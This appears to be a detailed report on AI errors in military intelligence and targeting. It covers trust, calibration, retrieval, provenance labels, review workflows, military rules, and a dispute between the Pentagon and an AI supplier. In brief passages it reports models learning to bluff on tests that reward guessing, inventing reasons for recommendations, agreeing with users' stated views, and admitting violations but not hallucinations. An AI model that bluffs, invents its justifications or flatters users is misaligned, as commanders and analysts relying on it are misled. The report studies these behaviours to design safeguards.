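| Question | Evidence from armed forces | Evidence from civilians |
|---|---|---|
| What makes people say they trust a tool? | Experiments with US officers and cadets | Surveys of the public |
| How often do people follow wrong advice from an unfamiliar tool? | West Point cadets | The public in nine countries |
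| Do people work less when a tool is confident? | Inferred from civilians | Fact-checkers |
| Do people check less when a tool is usually right? | Officers' testimony about Gaza, otherwise inferred | Medical studies and reviews of automation research |
| What happens to trust after a fabrication? | Inferred from civilians | Chatbot users' own accounts |

Inferences from paid volunteers to soldiers are uncertain because soldiers could check more or less than volunteers do. Soldiers train to follow procedures and may keep checking when a volunteer would stop, but they also work long shifts and often can't verify a claim with a web search.

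### Trust in a tool and trust in an institution

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected, and separates this from views about legitimacy or rightful conduct. This definition is sensible for a tool, but trust in an institution's intelligence is broader, because an ally who receives a report has to believe that the sender checked it and would admit a mistake.

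An analyst who notices that a chatbot has described a meeting that never happened can stop using the chatbot without outsiders losing confidence in the agency. But if the claim appears in an official report and readers later discover the error, they may reasonably doubt the agency's other reports, including those written without AI.

In the earlier example, 65 of 1,000 reports were wrong. If the reports carried labels, an ally who lost faith in chatbots could ignore the 100 that came from chatbot answers and lose 80 correct reports. Without labels, an ally would have to ignore all 1,000 to avoid all the chatbot's errors, and would lose 935 correct reports. Few allies would go that far, but they might ask for the underlying evidence each time, which would slow down a joint operation.

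None of the experiments and surveys described here asked whether a foreign government or a local community would believe the next report from an organisation that had issued a false one. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how people used a prediction, while Ryser and Lushenko asked about trust in a technology. In Birmingham, MPs criticised the chief constable for failing to find out about Copilot as well as for the false claims, which suggests that the way an institution handles an error may affect its reputation separately from the error itself.

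Blaming the software might protect an institution if outsiders accept that the fault lay in the tool. Lushenko expects that leaders who relied on AI in a failed war would still face consequences, from censure to removal from command. Allies and the public would also have good reason to hold the institution responsible, since it chose the tool and decided how much to check its output. If the institution replaced the tool, they still would not know whether its checking had improved.

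## Safeguards in the system and the workflow

An organisation that has acted on a false output can change the software, the way its staff handle the output, or both. Some safeguards make errors rarer, such as having a language model search documents before it answers. Others help people notice errors, such as a second review. Most of the evidence for technical safeguards comes from tests of language models on general knowledge, mathematics and science. The evidence for procedural safeguards comes largely from accidents and from experiments designed for other purposes.

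| Safeguard | Helps most with | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with source links | Fabrication | The source is out of date, or nobody opens the link |
| Abstention | Fabrication | The model is confident but wrong, or withholds too many right answers |
| Stated uncertainty | Fabrication and misclassification | The warning disappears when someone writes the report |
| Provenance labels | Finding claims that need more checking | Someone doesn't record the tool |
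| Independent verification | Any error, if the reviewer has separate evidence | Both reviewers rely on the same source |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Misclassification | The person sticks to a wrong first answer |
| Training with deliberate errors | Careless checking | Staff learn to spot only the planted kind |

### Retrieval with source links

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The model writes its answer from those passages and can attach a link to each claim. For example, an analyst who asks about a newly built depot gets an answer drawn from last week's reports. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations.

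They also explain why some remain. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will guess. The model can also miscount, or contradict the passages it was given. Yona and colleagues add that a model has to judge when to search, and what to do when a retrieved page conflicts with what it learned in training. They argue that current systems are poor at this and often search unnecessarily. A low error rate may therefore reflect a good document collection, and could rise sharply when the search fails.

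Retrieval can correct stale facts that a model learned in training, but not stale facts in the documents it retrieves. The chatbot that named the wrong British prime minister could have found the right one on any news site. At Minab, however, a link beside the target's description would have led to an incorrect entry in an official database.

A link also doesn't help if nobody opens it, or if it leads to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Even noticing the error may not be enough. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton found that people relied on a chatbot's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

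### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could train models to decline more questions, but popular tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so the best strategy for a high score is to always answer.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95 percent chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30 percent chance on the other 40. If it answers only the 60, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Guessing at the rest adds 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones:

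| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only when fairly sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the model that makes ten times as many errors scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained fabrications. They think adding more hallucination tests won't help much while developers compete mainly on tests that reward guessing.

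Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which contradicts its own formula). If a model is 75 percent sure, its expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so it gains nothing by answering. The expected score is 0.2 at 80 percent and −0.2 at 70 percent. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9.

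Some human exams have long used penalties like these, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold. One model could then do best at every threshold by declining more often as the penalty rises. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines will do best under a harsh penalty and one that rarely declines will do best under a mild penalty, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is the peer-reviewed version of the argument. Its abstract, which Synapse Social reproduces, calls tests that state the threshold "open rubric" evaluations.

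Some tests already penalise errors. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This is a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent, and that is low for a question about a possible target. With a penalty of 9, or a threshold of 90 percent, the earlier estimates would give Gemini 4 Carbon (59 percent right, 5 percent wrong) a score of 14 and Claude Fable 5.1 (68 percent right, 22 percent wrong) a score of −130. The comparison isn't fair, because both models might have declined more questions had they known of the higher penalty, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the threshold.

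Telling a model the penalty for errors doesn't guarantee that it will respond to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and recorded models' stated confidence. Average confidence barely changed, which is reasonable, because a penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is right. But the models also failed to abstain when the penalty was high enough that, given their stated confidence, abstaining was the better choice.

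*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new training method meant to let models adjust to a stated confidence threshold by themselves, without an outside rule that turns confidence into a decision. It reports that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to make them behave differently at different thresholds. An outside rule might still be better for an intelligence agency, because staff could set the software to hold back any answer below 90 percent confidence, see exactly what the rule was, and change it when the stakes changed.

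### Abstaining or expressing doubt

Yona and colleagues argue that models should express doubt instead of withholding every uncertain answer. If a model is accurately 60 percent confident in each of 100 answers, withholding them all avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If the model gives them with a suitable warning, the user gets the 60 right answers and knows that all 100 need checking.

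The better approach depends on who or what receives the answer. An analyst looking for leads would probably want the 60 percent answers, since checking leads is part of the job. A program that passes coordinates to another program can't do much with "possibly", so abstention is safer. Doubt is also easily dropped before a report reaches a commander. If a chatbot writes that a ship's cargo may include nuclear components, an analyst in a hurry can change "may include" to "includes", and a standard report may have no place for the original wording. Recording the confidence in a separate field that writers can't delete would help.

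Putting the same warning on every sentence wouldn't help readers choose what to check, so Yona and colleagues want the wording to match the model's "intrinsic uncertainty". By this they mean how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. An analyst can test this by repeating the question. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday was plainly unsure, but a reader who saw only one of its answers couldn't have known that.

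Yona and colleagues think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's words have to match only its own internal state, not the world. But a model can meet this goal and still be consistently wrong. For example, a model that learned an outdated fact from thousands of old web pages will repeat it confidently every time. They call these errors "honest mistakes", and the only remedy is to give the model better knowledge.

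### How accurate stated confidence is

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, both since superseded, were well calibrated on school mathematics and a set of difficult science questions, but the study counts these among its simpler tasks. Earlier research is more mixed. *I-CALM* (2026) cites studies in which models stated usable confidence levels, though the results depended on how the researchers worded the request. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident.

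Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its confidence less reliable, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) adds a second term to the reward, the Brier score. The model outputs a probability that its answer is right, and the penalty is the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence therefore gets a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, and one given with 30 percent confidence gets 0.09. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated probability matches its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

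Good calibration on average is still not enough to identify individual errors. A common measure of how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Yona and colleagues cite one study with an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, so the wrong answer had the higher score in roughly one pair out of five. Another found only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, when it wrote biographies. A question an analyst might ask about a little-known commander is closer to writing a biography than to solving a school mathematics problem.

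The mathematics results may not carry over for another reason. Developers can check a mathematical answer immediately, so they can train a model on millions of corrected examples, whereas an intelligence agency may never learn whether last year's answer about a depot was right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluated its training method on competition mathematics, and says that such a test measures calibration on the kind of task the model was trained for.

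Displaying the AI's probabilities helps if they are accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people who had to make every decision did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. A version with only three values worked about as well as the exact figures, so an agency may not need an elaborate display. The researchers compare this version to a traffic light, although participants saw percentages, not colours. But showing that the AI is confident could also discourage checking, since participants put in less effort when it was.

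### Provenance labels

A provenance label can record which tool produced a claim, what someone asked it, which sources it used and who has checked the result. The label helps later readers decide what to check. It doesn't prevent errors, but when someone finds one, staff can search for every other report that used the same tool or source.

The case for labels rests mainly on incidents where they were missing, such as those in Birmingham and over the Chinese ship. A label would have given officials a reason to look more closely, though not necessarily the time or inclination. The wording would matter too, since "well tested" could lead people to trust a system too much, as it did with the West Point cadets, while "AI-generated" might lead officers as wary as the Israeli personnel to reject correct reports.

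Labels fail when people leave them off. The Copilot search in Birmingham was unauthorised, so anyone who recorded it would have admitted breaking the rules. A ban on AI tools can therefore make their use harder to trace. Software can add labels automatically when staff work inside one system, but not when someone retypes an answer from a chatbot on their phone.

A general label such as "AI-assisted" will also become less useful as more reports carry it. Labels on individual claims would remain more useful. "Chatbot answer, no source found" and "machine translation, checked by a linguist against the recording" both describe AI-assisted claims, but a commander should treat them very differently.

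### What a second check adds

Suppose that 100 false claims enter a review. The first reviewer catches 80 percent of them, and a second reviewer, working independently, catches 80 percent of the rest:

100 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 4

Four errors remain. If the second reviewer instead sees only the finished report and can't trace its sources, the result may be worse. The 20 errors the first reviewer missed are probably plausible and consistent with the rest of the text. Even a second reviewer who is just as skilled and careful has nothing to compare them with, so in the worst case all 20 remain.

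The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches, which can be very different from the second reviewer's overall success rate. If each would catch 80 of 100 errors when working alone, they might both miss the same 20, or they might miss entirely different errors and together catch all 100. An organisation can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many errors get past both reviewers unless it knows that the misses are independent.

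Two reviewers are more independent if the second works from the original sources, or preferably different ones, and can't see the first reviewer's verdict. Reviewers can catch a stale record, such as the one at Minab, only by checking it against different evidence.

### A second AI model as checker

A second AI model could compare thousands of claims with their sources in the time a person needs for a few. Whether it removes many errors depends on the same overlap. Suppose that the first check leaves 20 errors, and that a share s of them are blind spots that the second model can't detect, perhaps because both models learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. If it catches 80 percent of the others, the number left is:

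20 × (s + 0.2 × (1 − s))

| Share of shared blind spots (s) | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 100% | 20 |

Some overlap is likely, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model grading test answers may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Asking a model to check itself is less promising still. Yona and colleagues describe research in which models trained to confess to misbehaviour learned to admit intentional violations but not hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error if nothing in its internal state distinguishes the error from a fact.

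These findings don't give a value for s, which will vary by task. A buyer can measure it by planting known errors in realistic documents, running the first check, and counting how many of the remaining errors the second model catches. A vendor's claim that its checker "catches 80 percent of errors" doesn't give s, because the figure isn't limited to errors that the first check missed.

The choice of the second model may matter less than what it is given. If it has the twelve intercepted messages and is asked to find the passage that supports each sentence of the summary, it could catch the invented meeting even if it shares all of the first model's false beliefs about the world. If it has only the summary, it is in the same position as the reviewer who sees a finished report.

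A checker can also raise false alarms. In the earlier example, a tool made 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. A checker that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct outputs would produce:

- correct flags: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- false flags: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- precision: 16 ÷ 65 ≈ 25 percent

Three in four flags would be mistaken, so analysts might learn to ignore them. But reading 65 flagged outputs takes far less time than reading 1,000, and would expose most of the errors if analysts took each flag seriously. A second model seems most useful for choosing which outputs people should check. Using it to replace the last person who reads the sources is much riskier.

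### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Another safeguard is to have analysts write down their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before they see the software's. The organisation can then review the cases where the two disagree. This suits image recognition, where the analyst can examine the same picture as the software. It would do little for an officer who has only a name and a score.

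In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered before seeing the AI's advice, and members of the public still accepted about 18 percent of its wrong advice. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments can't show whether people would have done worse that way.

Agarwal and colleagues studied a more elaborate version, in which a formula would combine the person's judgement with the AI's. They compared their fact-checkers with the best possible formula and attributed at least 7.7 percent of people's mistakes to poor use of the information they already had. But if the AI could decide the cases it was confident about, collecting people's judgements as well added almost nothing. They also note that people might exaggerate if they knew a formula would use their answers.

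People may also defend an answer too strongly once they have committed to it. The fact-checkers already gave their own evidence too much weight, and writing down a first answer could make that worse. Sending disagreements to a third person would reduce the risk.

Analysts should also withhold their first answer from the chatbot. Washington Technology describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as showing people evidence for what they already believed. It raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. If an analyst types "I think this is a launcher, do you agree?", the chatbot may agree, but its agreement would be very little evidence that the analyst is right.

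### Training with deliberate errors

Instructors can insert outputs they know are false among the ones analysts review, and later tell the analysts which they missed. This is meant to keep analysts checking a tool that is nearly always right. It also lets the organisation measure how often analysts catch errors.

The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from the earlier finding that people check a system more if they saw it make errors during their initial training. Feedback isn't enough on its own, though, since the fact-checkers stayed overconfident despite getting it every time.

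A small exercise gives only a rough estimate of how often an analyst catches errors. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If the analyst catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. A unit could pool results from several analysts, but it would then learn little about any one of them.

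The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Analysts who practise on misspelt names and impossible dates may still miss that a phone has changed hands. Too many planted errors could make people distrust a good tool, so instructors should count the correct outputs that analysts reject as well as the false ones they accept. If the exercise uses live work, someone has to make sure no planted error reaches a commander.

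### CSET's recommendations on design and training

In a 2024 brief published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues give the most detailed recommendations for military users. They propose qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular review of the policies that govern a system's use.

Kahn and colleagues base their argument for consistent design on airliners. Airbus software sets hard limits to stop pilots from making manoeuvres that could damage the aircraft. Boeing has traditionally warned pilots but let them override the limit. Both companies have good safety records, so Kahn and colleagues don't prefer either approach. They think the danger comes when a manufacturer departs from its own approach without telling users properly. Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 Max and did not explain it well to pilots. Pilots did not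 respond to the software's faults as Boeing had assumed, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The same could happen with a decision-support system. If a supplier replaces a tool's language model overnight, the screen looks the same, but the new model may answer questions that the old one declined. An analyst who had learned to treat an answer as a sign of confidence would now be wrong to do so.

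More warnings are not always better. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to work out what was happening. Tesla added more prominent warnings to its driver-assistance software after a recall of two million cars in 2023, but the update included no training and its instructions were easy to ignore. Within months, the American road-safety regulator began investigating the updated software.

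Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give commanders more specific advice:

- Decide when and where staff may use a system, and withdraw permission if conditions change.
- Train and examine operators, with stricter tests for those who support lethal decisions.
- Reassess the whole unit often, using logs of how it has used the system.
- Appoint an AI safety officer, much as units already have officers for weapons safety.
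- Record errors and harm, and share some of the reports publicly.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* makes essentially the same five recommendations. The logs and incident records may be the most valuable, because without them a unit can't tell whether the other measures are working.

Probasco and colleagues also suggest that, instead of displaying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", software could report that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with certain indicators. Readers could then ask how many past cases there were and whether this one resembles them. Nine cases out of ten would be much weaker support than 900 out of 1,000. Probasco and colleagues are also wary of explanations, citing research in which language models invented reasons for their recommendations and another study in which explanations made people more likely to accept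 wrong advice. An officer should therefore be able to open the evidence itself, not only the model's account of it.

These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them consists mostly of accidents. An accident can show that a safeguard was missing, but not how often it would have worked. Qualified operators were involved on the Vincennes, and the accident still happened. There is also no estimate of how many errors an AI safety officer prevents. Still, the recommendations are a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful strike, which is a good reason to adopt them before better evidence exists.

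### The cost in time

Armed forces use these tools largely to save time, and checking takes some of it back. Suppose that an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a summary from the sources, or 10 minutes with a language model. The summary contains 15 factual claims, and comparing one with its source takes two minutes:

| Method | Minutes | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 60 | – |
| AI draft, no checks | 10 | 50 |
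| AI draft, every claim checked once | 40 | 20 |
| AI draft, every claim checked twice | 70 | −10 |
| AI draft, five important claims checked twice | 30 | 30 |

Checking everything in an AI-written summary twice takes longer than writing the summary without AI. Checking only the claims that would change a decision, such as a ship's cargo or the current use of a building, preserves much of the time AI saves, as long as the analyst can tell which claims those are. This comparison slightly underestimates the time needed without AI, since people also make mistakes and somebody should check their work too.

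Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that requiring a person at every step can defeat automation's purpose of reducing the load on people under stress, and so cause accidents. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. The example is persuasive for launches, which are nearly identical each time and which engineers have tested thoroughly, but it applies much less to identifying a militant or a cargo.

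Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy for fact-checking was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people. A security agency could direct reviewers to uncertain outputs in the same way, but the policy treats all mistakes as equally serious and leaves confident errors unchecked. The agency would still need to check every output that could lead to a strike or an arrest, as well as a random sample of the confident ones.

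Managers also have to let staff use the time that software saves for checking. Probasco and colleagues warn that faster software leads organisations to expect more work from fewer people. If an analyst saves 30 minutes on a summary but is then given another to write, the analyst has no extra time for checking. When a decision must be made within a minute, as it was for the Patriot crew in 2003, most of these safeguards can't be used on the spot. Organisations must test the software, train staff and choose what the software displays beforehand.

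## Military rules, testing and outside oversight

Much of this preparation is optional. The strictest American testing rules cover autonomous weapons but not most of the databases, targeting software and chatbots that analysts use. An international declaration on training covers all of these, but no state has to follow it. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has made fast adoption its priority, and the office that tests its weapons has lost about three quarters of its staff.

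### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adapting enemy, and test it again after changes. They must also keep the chance of an unintended attack low. Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

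The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A lawyer could argue that targeting software built into a missile launcher is part of the weapon, but a separate program such as Maven, which supplies information for many kinds of strike, is probably excluded. A chatbot that helps write intelligence reports is certainly excluded. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what even the central term, "autonomous weapons", means.

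American intelligence agencies follow two directives from 2015 that apply whether or not an analyst used AI. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. It also defines common terms for probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Directive 206 requires citations that let a reader trace a claim to its source.

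An analyst who followed these standards could not present a chatbot's 60 percent guess about a ship's cargo as fact. But the directives leave the checking to analysts and their managers, and a citation of the cargo manifest would look correct even if a chatbot had added the nuclear connection. The directives are also written for finished analysis rather than every report military units send one another, so it is unclear whether they applied to the report on the Chinese ship.

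The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its Provision G, under which states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems, but it is a political promise with no inspections or penalties. States don't have to show that their training works, so an army could comply by giving an hour's lecture.

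A United Nations group of government experts is drafting rules that cover only lethal autonomous weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 included a duty to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", according to Kahn and colleagues. Negotiators weakened the draft at talks in Geneva in September 2026, where American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours of the last day pressing for changes, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post story. They dropped a clause that would have required a person to verify any target identified by AI before an attack. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of the same story, adds that they also removed the requirements for systems to act "predictably" and "reliably". Neither summary mentions the clause on automation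 bias, so it may still be in the draft.

Verification by a person would be hard to apply to missile defence, where a crew may have a minute or less. That is a good reason to make an exception but not to drop the clause, since an attacker choosing a building usually has more time. The draft is not currently binding. Delegates were due to meet again in November to decide whether to turn the talks into a formal mandate or a treaty.

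The British Ministry of Defence has a broader policy, Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry and puts into practice five principles from 2022, which require that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs and that the system be demonstrably reliable. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer who answers for the responsible use of AI. The scope is right, but the policy sets no error rate and gives teams considerable freedom to decide how much evidence of reliability is enough. It doesn't bind the police, so it wouldn't have applied to the Copilot search in Birmingham.

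| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about errors | Decision support and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Realistic tests and a low chance of unintended attacks | Mostly left out |
| US intelligence directives 203 and 206 | US intelligence agencies | Traceable sources and stated uncertainty | Covered when they contribute to finished analysis |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Training against automation bias | Covered |
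| UN expert group's draft | Nobody yet | Measures against automation bias, in the 2025 text | Left out |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Demonstrable reliability and users who understand the output | Covered |

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, whatever software they use. But it doesn't specify how recent an image must be or how many sources a claim needs, and courts and investigators usually examine these questions only after people have died.

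The Pentagon now has clearer rules for checking AI-generated code than for checking AI-generated intelligence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, review it before use, and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. For intelligence, officials told CNN that the military had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon could adapt the programming rules to intelligence reports with few changes, although analysts often can't test a claim about a ship as directly as programmers can test code by running it.

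### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes its aim of making the department an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, for access at every level of the department, and for contracts that allow any lawful use. Hegseth argues that rivals are adopting the same technology and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect systems.

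That argument is strong for some tasks. If a language model sorts maintenance records badly, a mechanic will probably notice, and months of delay would waste a lot of labour. Wide access also lets staff discover uses that a central office wouldn't think of. The argument is much weaker for a list of targets, where one mistake can kill a hundred people and nobody may notice it beforehand. A general preference for speed applies equally to both tasks and doesn't settle who should check the output, a question that matters more as the number of users grows.

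The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the approach to the intelligence agencies. President Trump signed it on 5 June, revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024. A framework issued with Biden's memorandum barred agencies from circulating an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

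The rule on warnings addressed almost exactly the problem in the ship case, but it evidently didn't help. The analyst may have ignored it or never heard of it, or the rule may not have applied to the report because the report drew partly on real intelligence. The ship case happened in the spring and the Minab strike also came before June, when Trump revoked the rule, so the revocation can't have caused either failure. It did remove a rule that the Pentagon could have enforced better afterwards.

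Trump's memorandum orders agencies to test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable. It also keeps commanders accountable, but the obligations it names there concern privacy and civil liberties, not accuracy. Agencies had 120 days to produce a curriculum that teaches staff about the limitations of current AI. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but according to Adevărul, officials were still revising it later that month.

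Observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution than in the administration's earlier, looser approach to AI companies. Both readings are reasonable, because the memorandum requires both speed and assurance and leaves most details of assurance to later documents. One of those documents is a classified annex, so outsiders may never be able to judge the whole policy.

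### The senators' letter and its aftermath

In September 2026, three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* quotes their letter to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The senators argued that agencies had put accelerating AI and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They criticised the revocation of Biden's memorandum and a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle. They warned that errors could weaken the trust of allies and the American public in US intelligence.

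The senators wanted inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to have unrestricted access to the Minab and ship cases. They also asked them to find out whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed, and to publish more of their findings. The request about undisclosed failures may be the most valuable, since both known cases became public largely because officials talked to reporters, and nobody can estimate how common such errors are from leaks alone.

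Parts of the letter go further than the evidence. The senators wrote that targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", but they cited two incidents, and at Minab the false entry was in a government database before any software recommended the site. They also wanted standards to ensure that no circulated intelligence product "contains AI-generated errors", which no agency that uses AI could guarantee. It would be easier to follow a rule that staff must trace the decisive claims to their sources before forces move, and an inspector could check whether they had done it.

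By late October, no inspector general appeared to have publicly announced the inquiry the senators wanted, though an inquiry may have begun privately. The senators are in the minority, so they can't compel witnesses on their own. Brest (2026), in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, reported in June that three inspectors general were about to examine the war with Iran, and this wider review might cover some of the same issues. But the Pentagon's inspector general has been under pressure. The House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* (2025) objected to his overhaul of the office and quoted experts who saw it as an attack on oversight.

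The Pentagon also intends to hold back its Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline might achieve little, because the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, although officials have described it as nearly complete for months. The Senate version would also seek to force the release of the report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators had not settled the final text.

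The Senate defense bill also has an AI provision, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly, to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress passes it, a principle that has so far depended on Pentagon policy would become law. The provision would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because people already had that authority and used it on the basis of a false record.

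### When a supplier limits the use of its model

The senators also accused the Pentagon of harassing an AI company that didn't want its products used in fully autonomous attacks. They did not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that existing models were not reliable enough to control weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It was willing to supply the military for many other purposes. It also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, more because of civil liberties than because of errors.

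A limit like this controls errors by keeping a model out of a task where nobody could catch its mistakes. The supplier is well placed to set one because it has tested the model more than any customer and has seen it fail. But the supplier may also be too cautious, or know too little about how a particular weapon uses the model. For example, a model that translates an operator's spoken commands needs a different kind of reliability from one that classifies a truck as a launcher or not.

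The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the military operates. It wanted access for all lawful purposes. This position also reflects a real concern about reliability, because a supplier could switch off its software during a war. Trump's memorandum therefore tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes could prevent some of the errors that occur when a supplier replaces a model without warning its users.

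A lawful use of an AI model can still be unreliable. Lawyers don't need to know how often a model is wrong to decide whether a commander may use it to choose targets. If a contract allows every lawful use, someone in the Pentagon has to decide which uses are accurate enough, and that requires testers with enough time to test the model and the authority to reject a use.

The dispute soon became more about power than reliability. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* reported that Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and that Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation, and the administration defended the designation as a lawful security measure. A headline carried with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that an appeals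 court had upheld the blacklisting. A court can rule on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier without assessing the accuracy of its models.

In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published the contracts, so outsiders don't know what limits they contain. The episode shows that one supplier's refusal does little to restrict a customer that can buy from its competitors. A limit on all suppliers would be harder to avoid, but only a government could impose it.

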